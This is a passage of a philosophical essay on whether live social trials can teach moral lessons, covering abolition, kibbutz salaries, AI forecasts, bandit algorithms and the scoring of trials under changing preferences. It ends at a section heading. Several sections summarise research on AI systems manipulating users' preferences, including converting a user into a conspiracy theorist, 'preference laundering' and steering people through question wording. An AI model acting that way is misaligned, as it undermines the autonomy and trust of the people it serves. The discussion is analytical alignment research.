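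In her 2014 Lindley Lecture, Anderson discussed what the experiment of emancipation tested. Fuerstein writes in *Democratic Experiments* that she describes a widespread assumption that freed people would work only enough to survive, and that the economy would suffer. Emancipation showed that economic incentives could get enough work done without force. Industrialisation also made prosperity less dependent on the kind of labour enslaved people had supplied.

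A finding about productivity cannot show that slavery was wrong, and the opposite finding would not have made it right. The finding mattered morally because the prediction rested on a belief that black people were naturally lazy and wanted little beyond subsistence. Once the prediction failed, it was harder to defend treating them as less than equal moral agents.

This was mostly a lesson about facts. A British voter who already knew how freed people would behave would have learned little more from this part of the experiment. Fuerstein thinks that emancipation also taught people something that a list of facts could not. He draws on John Dewey, who thought that emotion helps people notice what matters and that each person's judgements are "saturated" with the views of those around them. Slavery allowed only shallow and degrading relationships between white and black people, so white people's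 feelings were a poor guide to black people's concerns. Abolition began to make other relationships possible, and through these white people's feelings could become a better guide.

Fuerstein sees the same order of events in more recent cases. The US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954 despite enormous opposition, which took many years to fade. Same-sex marriage gained broad support in the United States after a series of legal victories, as more people came to know openly gay couples and their families. He cites research in which friendships across groups reduce hostility and integrated schools reduce unconscious bias.

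Fuerstein concludes that debate is often too conservative, because existing institutions shape the reactions people bring to it. For example, people who rarely meet anyone poor may oppose redistribution because they think the poor are lazy, but that segregation partly results from the tax system they are defending. Imagination has the same limits, because people use the same reactions to judge an imaginary society. If he is right, a community cannot come to understand an unfamiliar value system just by thinking harder about it.

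The best evidence that live trials can teach moral lessons that thought and simulation cannot comes from arguments about what freedom required after slavery. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares the systems of free labour that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people disputed the terms of their work and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them. Many of those abolitionists had reached the right conclusion about slavery without a live trial, but had too narrow an idea of what should replace it. They might have learned this just by asking the people concerned, but freed people could not bargain over actual terms of work until they had employers.

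### Real and imagined choices

Psychologists have tested on a smaller scale whether people choose differently when a dilemma seems real. Popper and Hänni describe two studies based on the trolley problem. In the first, by Patil and colleagues (2014), people in virtual reality were more willing to harm one person to save several than people considering the same kind of case in theory. In the second, by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), people who believed the electric shocks were real were more likely to shock one mouse to spare five others than people who faced only a theoretical choice. Popper and Hänni caution that the studies are small and that it is unclear how close virtual reality comes to real life.

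They suggest several reasons why imagined choices may mislead. A thought experiment always has an unstated third option, which is to stop thinking about it, and nobody dies if the reader does. People feel less pressure to get the answer right. They can also use their answer to show what kind of person they are without harming anybody, whereas refusing to divert a real trolley would let people die. And when people only imagine a choice, they may ignore a consideration that they could not ignore in a real one.

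Some questions are also hard to answer before the event. In one of Popper and Hänni's examples, an employee interrupts a meeting to criticise a boss who seems to be acting immorally. Even if everyone reacts as expected, the employee may be able to tell only afterwards whether the interruption was brave or arrogant. Popper and Hänni still think thought experiments are useful, because they remove irrelevant detail and help people weigh one value against another.

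None of this shows that people judge better when the choice is real. Someone who diverts the shock to a single mouse may have seen more clearly that five shocks are worse than one, or may have found it unbearable to do nothing while an experimenter watched. Real stakes make people try harder, but also give them reasons to panic or make excuses. A utilitarian who calls the new behaviour an improvement relies on a moral theory that the experiment did not test.

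As of December 2023, Popper and Hänni knew of no experiment on moral learning itself. They wanted to know whether people who had faced a real dilemma would act differently in the next one, and whether imagining the first would have had the same effect. To test whether experience changes people's judgement in a way that imagination doesn't, researchers could randomly assign people to live through a dilemma, imagine it or do neither, then give everyone a second one. To find out whether any change was for the better, they would need a further test that people with different moral views could accept, such as whether participants had become less easily swayed by the wording of a question or the race of the victim.

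### A structured trial in a pandemic

Klenk and Van de Poel based their 2021 proposal on the same idea, that reliable moral judgement needs relevant experience. Neither governments nor their critics had experienced lockdowns on that scale, so more debate might have led only to paralysis. Klenk and Van de Poel compare this with people who become vegetarians after seeing an animal slaughtered, though they call such evidence anecdotal and know of no example involving disease.

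Countries were already trying different measures, but without a hypothesis to test or the similar groups that Klenk and Van de Poel require. Sweden, for example, relied more on individual responsibility than other countries did. By December 2020, its death rate was lower than those of Italy, Spain and the United States but much higher than those of Norway and Denmark. Public support for its government's measures was about average among 14 advanced economies. We can learn little from these figures about whether Sweden struck the right balance, because the countries also differed in geography, population and culture.

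Comparing regions of one country, as they suggest, would remove some of those differences. But the deaths would still be permanent, and the people who died could not join the discussion afterwards. If survivors of a lax policy say that the freedom was worth the risk, they are judging a risk that turned out well for them.

Klenk and Van de Poel cite philosophers who doubt that moral testimony, even from a reliable source, can replace first-hand experience. The proposal also relies on this claim, which could undermine it, because a national government that reads reports from two regions is relying on testimony. If the government cannot learn the moral lesson from testimony, only the people who took part in the experiment can learn it from the trial. If it can, it might also have learned from people who had lived through earlier epidemics. Live trials are therefore most useful to outsiders when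 the situation is new and they have nobody to ask.

### Reasons to distrust the verdict

People tend to approve of what they are used to, which affects their judgment of the old arrangement as much as the new one. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Fuerstein mentions the view that women who leave work to raise children are following their own preferences. If workplaces make it hard to combine work and raising children, those preferences may partly be a response to that difficulty, so a survey that found most women content would not show that the arrangement was fair.

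Fuerstein's own argument has the same weakness. If institutions shape people's moral reactions, new institutions will shape their reactions after a trial, just as the old ones did before it. He answers that after abolition, white people's view of black people became more accurate as well as more sympathetic. This answer is convincing for abolition because the old view included false beliefs about black people's character, which anyone could check. It helps less with Degania, where members who changed their minds about private salaries need not have been wrong about any fact.

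The people who report the result may also have an interest in it. *Jubilee's Experiment* shows that measuring the success of British emancipation became crucial to the American struggle over slavery. Black and white abolitionists used the Caribbean colonies as propaganda, while the daily lives of freed people complicated the story. Britain also had a stake in the outcome. *Emancipation to Indenture* argues that failure in the sugar colonies would have seriously damaged British efforts against slavery elsewhere. It describes the indentured labourers who migrated to the Caribbean as a disagreeable but vital support for the policy. Chinese officials similarly spent more on a policy while it was on trial. The success of free labour in the Caribbean is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because Britain intervened in the experiment.

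Even an honest report depends on what its writer chooses to measure. In 1842 a parliamentary committee blamed falling sugar production on high wages and the difficulty of getting steady labour. A freed labourer who could refuse long hours and ask for better pay might have described the same facts as a success. If the committee's figures had been the only record, emancipation would have looked like a failed experiment.

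Whoever ends up in power also helps decide what counts as progress. Fuerstein's *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* suggests that the idea of progress may be tied to certain liberal commitments. If so, a liberal society reviewing its own history would tend to find that its experiments had gone well. Anderson's proposal to judge the process instead of the outcome reduces this problem, but people with different values may also disagree about what counts as a bias.

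Popper and Hänni accept the objection that repeating a trial helps less than it seems to if every trial shares a bias. Suppose a new arrangement has a 1/3 chance of being good, and a community that tries it reports a good result with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. After three favourable reports with independent errors, the chance that it is good rises to 80%. If a shared bias means that the three communities always report the same thing, their reports provide no more evidence than one, and the chance rises only to 50%. Popper and Hänni recommend looking for and correcting for particular biases, such as people's tendency to care more about victims they can see. They also expect to learn little from trials about effects on the far future, because the results will not be available in time.

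These are mostly reasons for doubting anybody's moral judgement, including judgements about imaginary cases. A live trial has an advantage only if it lets somebody contradict the people who designed it. Anderson thinks trials are more likely to correct systematic biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. Freed people in the Caribbean forced their way into that role. If they had stayed silent, the same trial could have confirmed what planters already believed.

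### The simulation dilemma

If the main obstacle is that people cannot imagine a new way of life well enough, a computer might simulate it for them. Popper and Hänni reply that a crude simulation may leave out whatever matters morally, while one good enough to include it might have to contain conscious beings. People would have most of the same reasons to treat those beings well as they have to treat anyone else well. Testing a cruel value system on them would then be a cruel act, because it would protect one population by harming another.

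This dilemma is weaker for predictions than for simulations. An insurer can predict how many drivers will crash without simulating any driver's mind. An AI system might predict from millions of people's writings how kibbutz members would feel after a year of private salaries, without creating anyone who has those feelings. But it would rely on records of people who had lived under existing institutions. A system trained on what Europeans wrote before 1750 would have had plenty of material about slavery, but very little of it by people who had been enslaved. It might have accurately predicted what Europeans would say while reproducing the mistakes behind their views.

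### Learning and becoming

Torges thinks that even a perfect prediction of how someone's values would change can't replace living through the change. Proponents of the long reflection once expected it to last thousands of years, but some now think it could take weeks or months with help from AI. Torges responds that AI can greatly speed up learning facts, but not becoming a different person. Someone who wants revenge will still want it after hearing that they would give up that desire if they became wiser. They would have to become wiser themselves, which takes the time of a human life.

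Predicting a person's choice directly does not help either, because a person who hears the prediction will take it into account when choosing. Torges argues that if the prediction is still correct, either the person would have made the same choice anyway or the prediction caused it. For example, if an AI had told Degania's members at the start of their trial that 85% of them would vote for private salaries, it might have persuaded some doubters that resistance was pointless. Handing the decision to an AI does not avoid the problem, because people must first decide which AI to trust and whether it should follow the values they have now or the ones they would come to have.

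Torges's argument works better against replacing people's choices than against using AI as a source of evidence. He accepts that a prediction can be an input to a decision, and the result of a live trial is also only an input. If Degania's members had known in advance that they would approve of salaries after a year, they would still have had to decide whether that approval was worth anything, just as they did after living through it. A trial changes the people who take part, but that also gives outsiders reason to distrust their approval. If the aim is evidence rather than personal change, a good prediction might provide much of what a trial would.

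### AIs that do philosophy

Besides predicting people's reactions, an AI might work out which values are right. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that this is possible and might be quick, because philosophy mostly needs no experiments in the physical world. The blogger puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution never selected people for philosophical ability, yet they know some philosophical truths, so a general ability to reason may be enough.

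In one plan in the post, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about ethics. The post concedes that good reasoning may not be enough if the AI starts with the wrong moral intuitions. If Fuerstein is right, some of the intuitions it would need come from relationships that people have not yet had. A related worry is that an AI might have to feel pleasure and pain to understand their value. The post's answer is to build conscious AIs for the task, but that would bring back Popper and Hänni's dilemma, since the experiment might wrong the AIs themselves.

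Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is less sure that there is a correct answer to find. Moral philosophy often consists of extending familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases, such as the use of pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single right way to do this, but people could still care whether an AI does it in a way they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to reason this way, and worries more about whether they will do so.

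Training AIs to reason about ethics is difficult because there are no results to check their answers against. Developers can grade a forecast once the event has happened, and can test safety arguments on less dangerous systems. They can also observe which moral views people come to agree on, but agreement does not show that the views are right. Human philosophers have the same problem, and live trials do not solve it, since people still have to judge the outcomes. Carlsmith's proposals include training AIs on examples of people extending a principle to new cases that arise in practice, which he prefers to academic argument. He would also let AIs reflect on their own values in a contained setting and study what happens.

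Carlsmith's main example of a risk applies directly to AI moral advice. An advanced AI may be able to predict how people's answers to a question will change with its wording. It then cannot avoid manipulating them just by asking what they want, because the wording may decide the answer. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of this kind could be an existential catastrophe, although he expects most philosophical mistakes by AIs to be less serious and correctable. Members of a kibbutz who took an AI's advice on equality might be unable to tell whether it had informed or steered them. In an ordinary trial, they could at least compare the advice with their own experience.

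### Forecasts before trials

AI advice can make trials safer without replacing them. Take the community in the first worked example, where the new arrangement has a one-in-three chance of being good and a bad result becomes a permanent trap with probability *q*. Suppose an AI forecasts whether the arrangement is good, and is right 80% of the time both when it is good and when it is bad. The community can ignore the forecast, adopt the arrangement permanently if the forecast is favourable, or run a trial only if the forecast is favourable.

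| Policy | Expected total | When *q* is 0 | When *q* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Try without a forecast | 6.8 − 1.8*q* | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Adopt permanently if the forecast is favourable | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Try only if the forecast is favourable | 6.76 − 0.36*q* | 6.76 | 6.58 |

Used alone, the forecast would have to be right more than 93% of the time to do better than a trial that the community can freely undo. But if the community uses an 80% forecast to decide whether to try an arrangement, it does better than by trying without one whenever *q* is above about 3%. The forecast reduces the chance of entering a bad arrangement from 67% to 13%, and the trial then reveals some of the forecast's mistakes.

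The community also has to know that the forecast is right 80% of the time. If it is no better than a coin toss, trying the new arrangement only after a favourable forecast is worth 6.4 − 0.9*q*, which is less than staying with the old arrangement when *q* is above 4/9. Measuring the forecast's accuracy requires comparing earlier forecasts with what people concluded after real trials. Bentham's Bulldog notes that if moral truth depends on what people would care about in other circumstances, researchers can use their reactions to verify an AI's answers. But researchers can observe those reactions only if someone puts people in those circumstances.

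Small, reversible trials could therefore be useful even when their own results matter little, because they would show how far to trust forecasts about larger trials. If a system had correctly forecast how fifty kibbutzim would judge private salaries after trying them for a year, its forecast for the fifty-first would deserve some trust. But it would have no comparable record on a permanent change that also shaped how the next generation judged the result.

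## How to score a trial when preferences change

Preferences can change for two reasons. They may drift over the years whether or not anybody runs a trial. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions they grew up in, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. The trial may also influence the people who live through it, so that they judge it by preferences they would not otherwise have had. A community can respond to drift by testing again when old results go out of date, but further tests do not settle the disagreement that influence creates about whose verdict counts.

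### Results that go out of date

In the first worked example, one trial showed whether the new arrangement was worth 0.9 or 0.3 per period, against 0.6 for the old one, and the result held for all ten periods. Suppose instead that members' wants shift after period 5, so that the new arrangement again has a one-in-three chance of being worth 0.9, whatever it was worth before. A community that tries it in period 1, keeps the better arrangement through period 5 and then goes back to the old one can expect a total of 0.5 + 4 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.6 = 6.3. If it runs a second trial in period 6 and keeps the better arrangement after that, it can expect 6.6. A community that relies on its first result for all ten periods can expect only about 6.13, because a third of the time it stays with an arrangement that is now worth 0.5 on average.

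If preferences change every period, what a trial shows in the first period is useless by the second. A trial is then worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.9, less than the 6.0 from never trying. Running a new trial at the start of each stable spell of *m* periods gains 0.1*m* − 0.2 per spell compared with never trying, so with these payoffs testing is worthwhile only if preferences stay the same for more than two periods at a time.

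A learner that tests repeatedly must also decide how to use old results. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) start from UCB, a standard algorithm that scores each option by its average payoff so far, plus a bonus that is larger for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest score. After a sudden change in payoffs, the averages still include results from before the change. They analyse two remedies. The first gives each payoff less weight as it ages. With a discount of 10% a period, a result from ten periods ago counts about a third as much as a new one. The second is a sliding window, which drops every result older than a fixed number of periods.

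They also prove that algorithms tuned for a stable world must do badly in a changing one. In a stable world, the best algorithms keep regret to order log *T*, where *T* is the number of periods, by almost never rechecking an option that once looked poor. This makes them slow to detect when that option improves. If sudden changes are possible, their regret is at least of order *T*/log *T*. For 10,000 periods, ignoring constants, that is about 1,100, while algorithms designed for change can get close to 100. A society that never reconsiders practices it once rejected has the same weakness.

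No single rule for forgetting old results is ideal. A window has to be long enough to keep useful results but short enough to drop misleading ones. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that no window length gives sliding-window UCB the best possible growth in regret, even if payoffs change at most once.

### The price of drift

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, work out how much a learner loses when payoffs drift. They take the largest change in any option's expected payoff in each period, on a scale from 0 to 1, and cap the sum of these changes at *V*. Regret is the learner's expected shortfall against somebody who always knows which option is currently best. For a fixed number of options, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee over *T* periods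 is of order *V*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3). The table gives this regret for 10,000 periods, ignoring constants.

| Total change *V* | Regret | Average loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 464 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

To see where the formula comes from, divide time into blocks of *D* periods and suppose that in each block one option, chosen at random, beats the rest by 1/√*D*. That advantage is too small to detect reliably within the block, so the learner loses about √*D* per block, or *T*/√*D* in all. Shorter blocks increase the total loss, but they also use up the permitted change faster, because each new block shifts payoffs by 1/√*D*. The shortest blocks that keep the total change within *V* have length (*T*/*V*)^(2/3), which gives the formula. When *V* is 1, there are about 22 blocks of 464 periods, and the learner loses about 22 in each.

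Besbes and colleagues' algorithm nearly matches this limit by restarting from scratch at regular intervals. Ignoring constants, it restarts every 464 periods when *V* is 1 and every 100 when *V* is 10. If *V* grows in proportion to time, the average loss never shrinks. The worst case involves many small shifts. When the best option changes only a fixed number of times, learners can keep regret to roughly order √*T*, so a few abrupt changes in values may be easier to follow than a long, gradual one.

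When preferences drift, a community therefore needs to repeat its trials, which means it loses more by making an irreversible commitment. If preferences stay the same, a community that has seen a good result loses nothing by making the new arrangement permanent. If they shift after period 5, it loses 0.8, because it gets an average of 2.5 over the last five periods instead of the 3.3 it could expect by testing again.

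Risking a trap also becomes harder to justify. Suppose, as before, that a bad result traps the community with probability *q*, leaving it with 0.3 a period. Running both trials is then better than never trying only if *q* is below about 0.22, half the limit of 4/9 in a stable world. When *q* is 0.3, the community should skip the first trial and run only the second, because a trap from the first trial would last to the end, while anything learned from it would stop being useful halfway through.

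### Telling drift from noise and influence

People sometimes change their answers without any lasting change in their values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked just over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of three to five sessions over about two weeks, and six of the questions were asked repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

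Some participants came to rely more heavily on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really cared about, or they may just have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices cannot show which. The difference matters for scoring a trial because a community should average over many old answers if answers vary at random, but discount the old ones if values have really changed.

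Random variation can also look like a trend. Suppose 40 of a kibbutz's 100 members favour private salaries, and each member has a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer at the next vote for no lasting reason. Expected support rises to 43 because there are more opponents than supporters who could switch.

To separate influence from drift, a community needs to know what would have happened without the trial. If support for salaries rises from 40% to 60% in a kibbutz that tries them, and from 40% to 48% in a similar one that does not, then 8 points are probably drift and the other 12 influence. If some members of the second kibbutz came to support salaries after watching the first, the trial's influence was more than 12 points.

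### Why better data cannot settle influence

The bounds for drift assume that Besbes and colleagues' learner and the all-knowing chooser face the same sequence of payoffs whatever they do. The bounds do not apply if living on private salaries changes what members value, because their regret then depends on which standard they use, as it did for the man who feared becoming boring. Some older bandit models let a choice affect later payoffs. In 1974, for example, Gittins and Jones studied machines that change only when somebody plays them. But all the payoffs in those models are still measured by the same standard, and a choice that influences members' values can change the standard too.

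Discounting old verdicts also becomes risky when a trial changes people's preferences, because the community then discards what members thought before the trial and keeps only the opinions the trial produced. A community can discount them when preferences simply drift, since they no longer describe what anybody wants.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem for AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In a standard model, an agent's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. They add the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change this state too, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the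 standards of every version of the person that could exist.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently values being shown them at −100 each time, but once converted he will value it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. With three or more steps, a system that maximises this total will convert him.

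Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right standard, because people's judgement depends on what the influence is. It seems obvious that the converted Bob's opinion should not count. If the person were instead a reluctant patient who comes to value therapy, many people would trust the later opinion, even with the same numbers.

### Eight ways to keep score

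Suppose a kibbutz shares income equally and is considering private salaries for the next ten periods. Members initially value sharing at 0.6 a period and salaries at 0.4. After one period on salaries, they permanently acquire a new standard, by which sharing is worth 0.5 and salaries 0.9. The figures are all known in advance, so the only problem is which standard to use.

| Policy | By the initial standard | By the acquired standard | By the standard held in each period |
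|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sharing | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Try salaries once, then return | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Keep salaries throughout | 4.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the standard. Applied to the kibbutz, they give the following advice.

| Whose preferences count | Advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Members as they are at the start | Keep sharing | Existing values may become entrenched |
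| Members as they are in each period | Adopt salaries | Changing people can be the easiest way to satisfy them |
| Members as they are at the end | Adopt salaries | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Members as they are now, looking one period ahead | Keep sharing | Later harm goes unnoticed |
| Members as they would have become without the trial | Keep sharing | A trial cannot improve anyone's values |
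| Members in each period, with all influence forbidden | Keep sharing | Often only inaction remains |
| Members with the "correct" values | Depends on the values | Somebody has to choose them |
| Every version of the members that could exist | Keep sharing | One version can block any change |

Scoring a trial by members' initial preferences can still give a system reason to manipulate them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will draw him back if he begins to recover. The initial standard can even lead a system to change people in ways they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that scored outcomes by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him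 there.

Counting satisfaction in each period has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that looks far enough ahead will irreversibly change someone's preferences if the change raises their long-run average satisfaction enough. In the kibbutz example, looking two periods ahead is enough. A longer future favours the trial here only because the changed members have more time to be satisfied, whereas earlier it favoured trials because a community had more time to use what it learned.

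Judging everything by final preferences gives earlier objections no weight. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them, so a system can gain by flattering or persuading its judges. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who talked to manipulative AI agents came to rate harmful options higher and the best options lower. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the long-term version of this "preference laundering", in which a system gradually gives users preferences that serve its own objectives, then satisfies them.

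Both methods also compare scores from different versions of the members, so they have the same problem of units as comparisons between moral theories. For example, halving the acquired standard's numbers makes adopting salaries worth 4.5 by the final standard, against 6.0 for keeping sharing, which reverses the advice.

Looking only one period ahead may avoid influence that takes time to become rewarding, but it can favour influence that is rewarding immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which users enjoy briefly before they lose trust in the site. A one-off bonus of more than 0.2 would likewise make a short-sighted kibbutz choose salaries, whatever happened later.

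Scoring a trial by the preferences people would have had without it takes account of preferences that would have drifted anyway. If members would have acquired the new standard from period 6 without a trial, the best plan is to share for five periods and then adopt salaries, which is worth 7.5. But a trial scored this way gets no credit for teaching people to want something better than they otherwise would have.

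Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every attainable version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. It then drops any of these policies if another of them is better by at least one version's standard and worse by none. In the kibbutz, even a single period of salaries fails, because it scores 0.2 lower than sharing by the initial standard. It would pass if members also received a benefit worth at least 0.2 by both standards, such as a grant for taking part. ParetoUD therefore allows some trials, but it usually rejects a change meant to replace one set of values with another.

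Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight methods either permit undesirable influence or forbid too much. They assume full knowledge of preferences and how those preferences change, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty.

### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is normal and unavoidable, so the aim should be to govern it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In their proposal, an AI system tries to improve a person's real well-being over time, subject to limits on how it may change them. It may shift the person's preferences or beliefs only so far. It must also limit conflict between the layers of their preferences, such as immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. At the end, the person must endorse the whole course of events by the preferences they have then.

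The endorsement test has the weakness of any final standard, since the converted Bob would pass it. The test for inner conflict does not reliably exclude him either. A kibbutz member who enjoys a private salary but identifies as a socialist feels a conflict, and a trial could remove it by making them stop caring about socialism. Most of the protection therefore comes from the cap on influence, and somebody has to decide how high to set that cap. Well-being, which the system is supposed to improve, is also unobservable, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge.

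A cap on only the change from one year to the next still lets people move a long way in small steps, as Ullmann-Margalit warned. A cap on total change from the starting point prevents this. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who set such a limit for themselves. In one simulation, a user starts with an opinion of −1 and a platform keeps recommending content at +1. The best of three strategies for the user is to let their opinion move but bring it back to within 0.1 of where it began by the end of each block of time. A community could similarly alternate between trying a new arrangement and returning to the old one. This would protect members from manipulation, but it would also prevent them from being convinced by a good trial.

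### Giving every self a share

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise between earlier and later preferences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The executive uses its own beliefs about what will happen, but takes a weighted average of how much each self values the outcome. If self *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and gives an outcome the value *U*ᵢ, then

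value of the outcome = Σ *w*ᵢ × *U*ᵢ, where the weights add up to 1.

The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value. Pettigrew has also applied this account to nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein had pointed out that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. On Pettigrew's approach, later approval counts in a nudge's favour, but is not enough on its own to justify it.

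In the kibbutz example, suppose the members' present selves have weight *w* and their later selves have weight 1 − *w*. If they keep sharing, their standard stays the same, so both selves value the result at 6.0. If they adopt salaries, the present selves value the result at 4.0 and the later selves at 9.0, for a weighted average of 9 − 5*w*. They should therefore adopt salaries only if *w* is below 0.6.

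Pettigrew thinks the weights should depend partly on how closely two selves are connected, for instance by shared memories and values. A present self may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices it benefits from. These considerations leave a wide range of reasonable weights, so Burri (2022) objects in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that they give little practical guidance. Fernando can irrevocably commit part of his pension to charity, but knows that by retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew would have him follow his present values, since he is closer to his present self than to his retired self. By the same reasoning, Fernanda, who prefers portraits now but will prefer charity later, should commit herself to the portraits.

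Burri suggests that Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but it does not help a community running a trial to find out which values are better, because the community would need the answer before it could set the weights.

The weighted average also needs a common unit. Pettigrew discusses several ways to find one, including the zero-one rule, which gives each self's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. If the only outcomes are permanent sharing and permanent salaries, keeping sharing now scores 1 with both selves, while adopting salaries scores 0 with the present self and 1 with the later one. The average is 1 for sharing and 1 − *w* for salaries, so the kibbutz should never adopt salaries if its present members have any weight. This choice of unit moves the threshold from 0.6 to zero.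 If Paul is right that people cannot know what a transformative experience will be worth to them, the kibbutz cannot know the later self's figures anyway.

Final approval can be too low as well as too high, because some changes make the later self a harsher critic. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh could write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. But writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she had not bothered. If she does not write it, she will wish she had. Similarly, a trial of equality could make members so alert to unfairness that they rated it a failure, even though it had worked well by their original standard.

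### When the selves are generations

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew says that changing values also raise problems for societies that try to shape the far future. His account suggests a way to extend the theory, in which each generation makes decisions for a while and then hands over to the next. Carroll and colleagues likewise think their model could describe the changing values of a whole society.

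The analogy weakens the case for weighting by connection. Someone may reasonably care less about a distant future self with whom they share little. But later generations are other people, and sharing few memories or values with us does not obviously reduce their claims. Also, a person who makes a sacrifice may live to enjoy the benefit, whereas a later generation cannot repay an earlier one that made a sacrifice for it.

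The idea that we owe something to our past selves may apply better to generations than to a single person. Degania's members in 2007 lived on what its founders had built, so on this view the founders' belief in equal sharing deserved some weight. In the example, if present and future members count equally, the initial standard has a weight of 0.5 and the kibbutz should adopt salaries. If the founders receive a quarter of the total weight and the other two groups share the rest equally, the initial standard's weight rises to 0.625 and the kibbutz should keep sharing. But the founders no longer have a stake in the outcome, so a present member who is struggling under equal sharing might reasonably object to letting the founders' wishes decide it.

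The number of people can change too. Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that every possible outcome contains the same number of selves, which is unrealistic for a society. Suppose everyone who lives under an arrangement gets equal weight, and 100 present members are considering salaries. If salaries would lead to a later generation of 300, the present members have a quarter of the weight and should adopt them. If the later generation would be 50, the present members have two-thirds of the weight and should refuse. The value per person is the same in both cases, so equal weighting could favor a value system simply because it produces more people who share it.

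Children also make it harder to say what counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues define it by comparison with what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. An adult who moves from equal sharing to private salaries has earlier preferences that can serve as a baseline. A child born during the trial has no earlier preferences, and a child raised under the old arrangement would have acquired values from it too. If a community treats those values as the child's natural ones, it favours the old arrangement just because it came first.

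Two communities could raise children under different arrangements and later ask each group to judge both. If both groups preferred the same one, the preference would be harder to attribute to upbringing. If each preferred its own, a vote within either community would mostly reflect how its members were raised.

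## How hard adopted values are to reverse

In the first worked example, a trial was worth running only if *q*, the probability that a bad result becomes permanent, was below 4/9. To estimate *q*, a community has to know what would stop it from going back. The law is usually the easiest obstacle to see, but other obstacles are often harder to remove.

### What a return would need

| What has changed | Example | What a return would need |
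|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions | People have died or a species is extinct | Often nothing would be enough |
| The people or culture that could object | A persecuted sect has disappeared | Survivors, or records good enough to revive its practices |
| Who holds power | A party has purged its opponents | Rulers who give way, or rivals who can remove them |
| The law | A constitution contains the new rule | Enough votes to repeal it |
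| What people want | Children have grown up approving of the change | People who still want the old arrangement, or come to want it |

MacAskill gives two religious examples in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Later Catholics could regret the crusade but could not bring back a way of life that nobody still practiced. England's religious changes in the sixteenth century were easier to undo. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Mary's policy ended soon after her death because many Protestants had survived and Elizabeth was one of them.

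A full return may need several things at once. Suppose a community has a 90% chance of getting the votes to restore its old rules, an 80% chance of still having people who know how the old arrangement worked, and a 50% chance that enough members still want it. If these chances are independent, the community has a 36% chance of returning after a bad result. That makes *q* 64%, whereas a lawyer who looked only at the rules would have put it at 10%. With *q* at 64%, the community should not run the trial.

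### Prohibition

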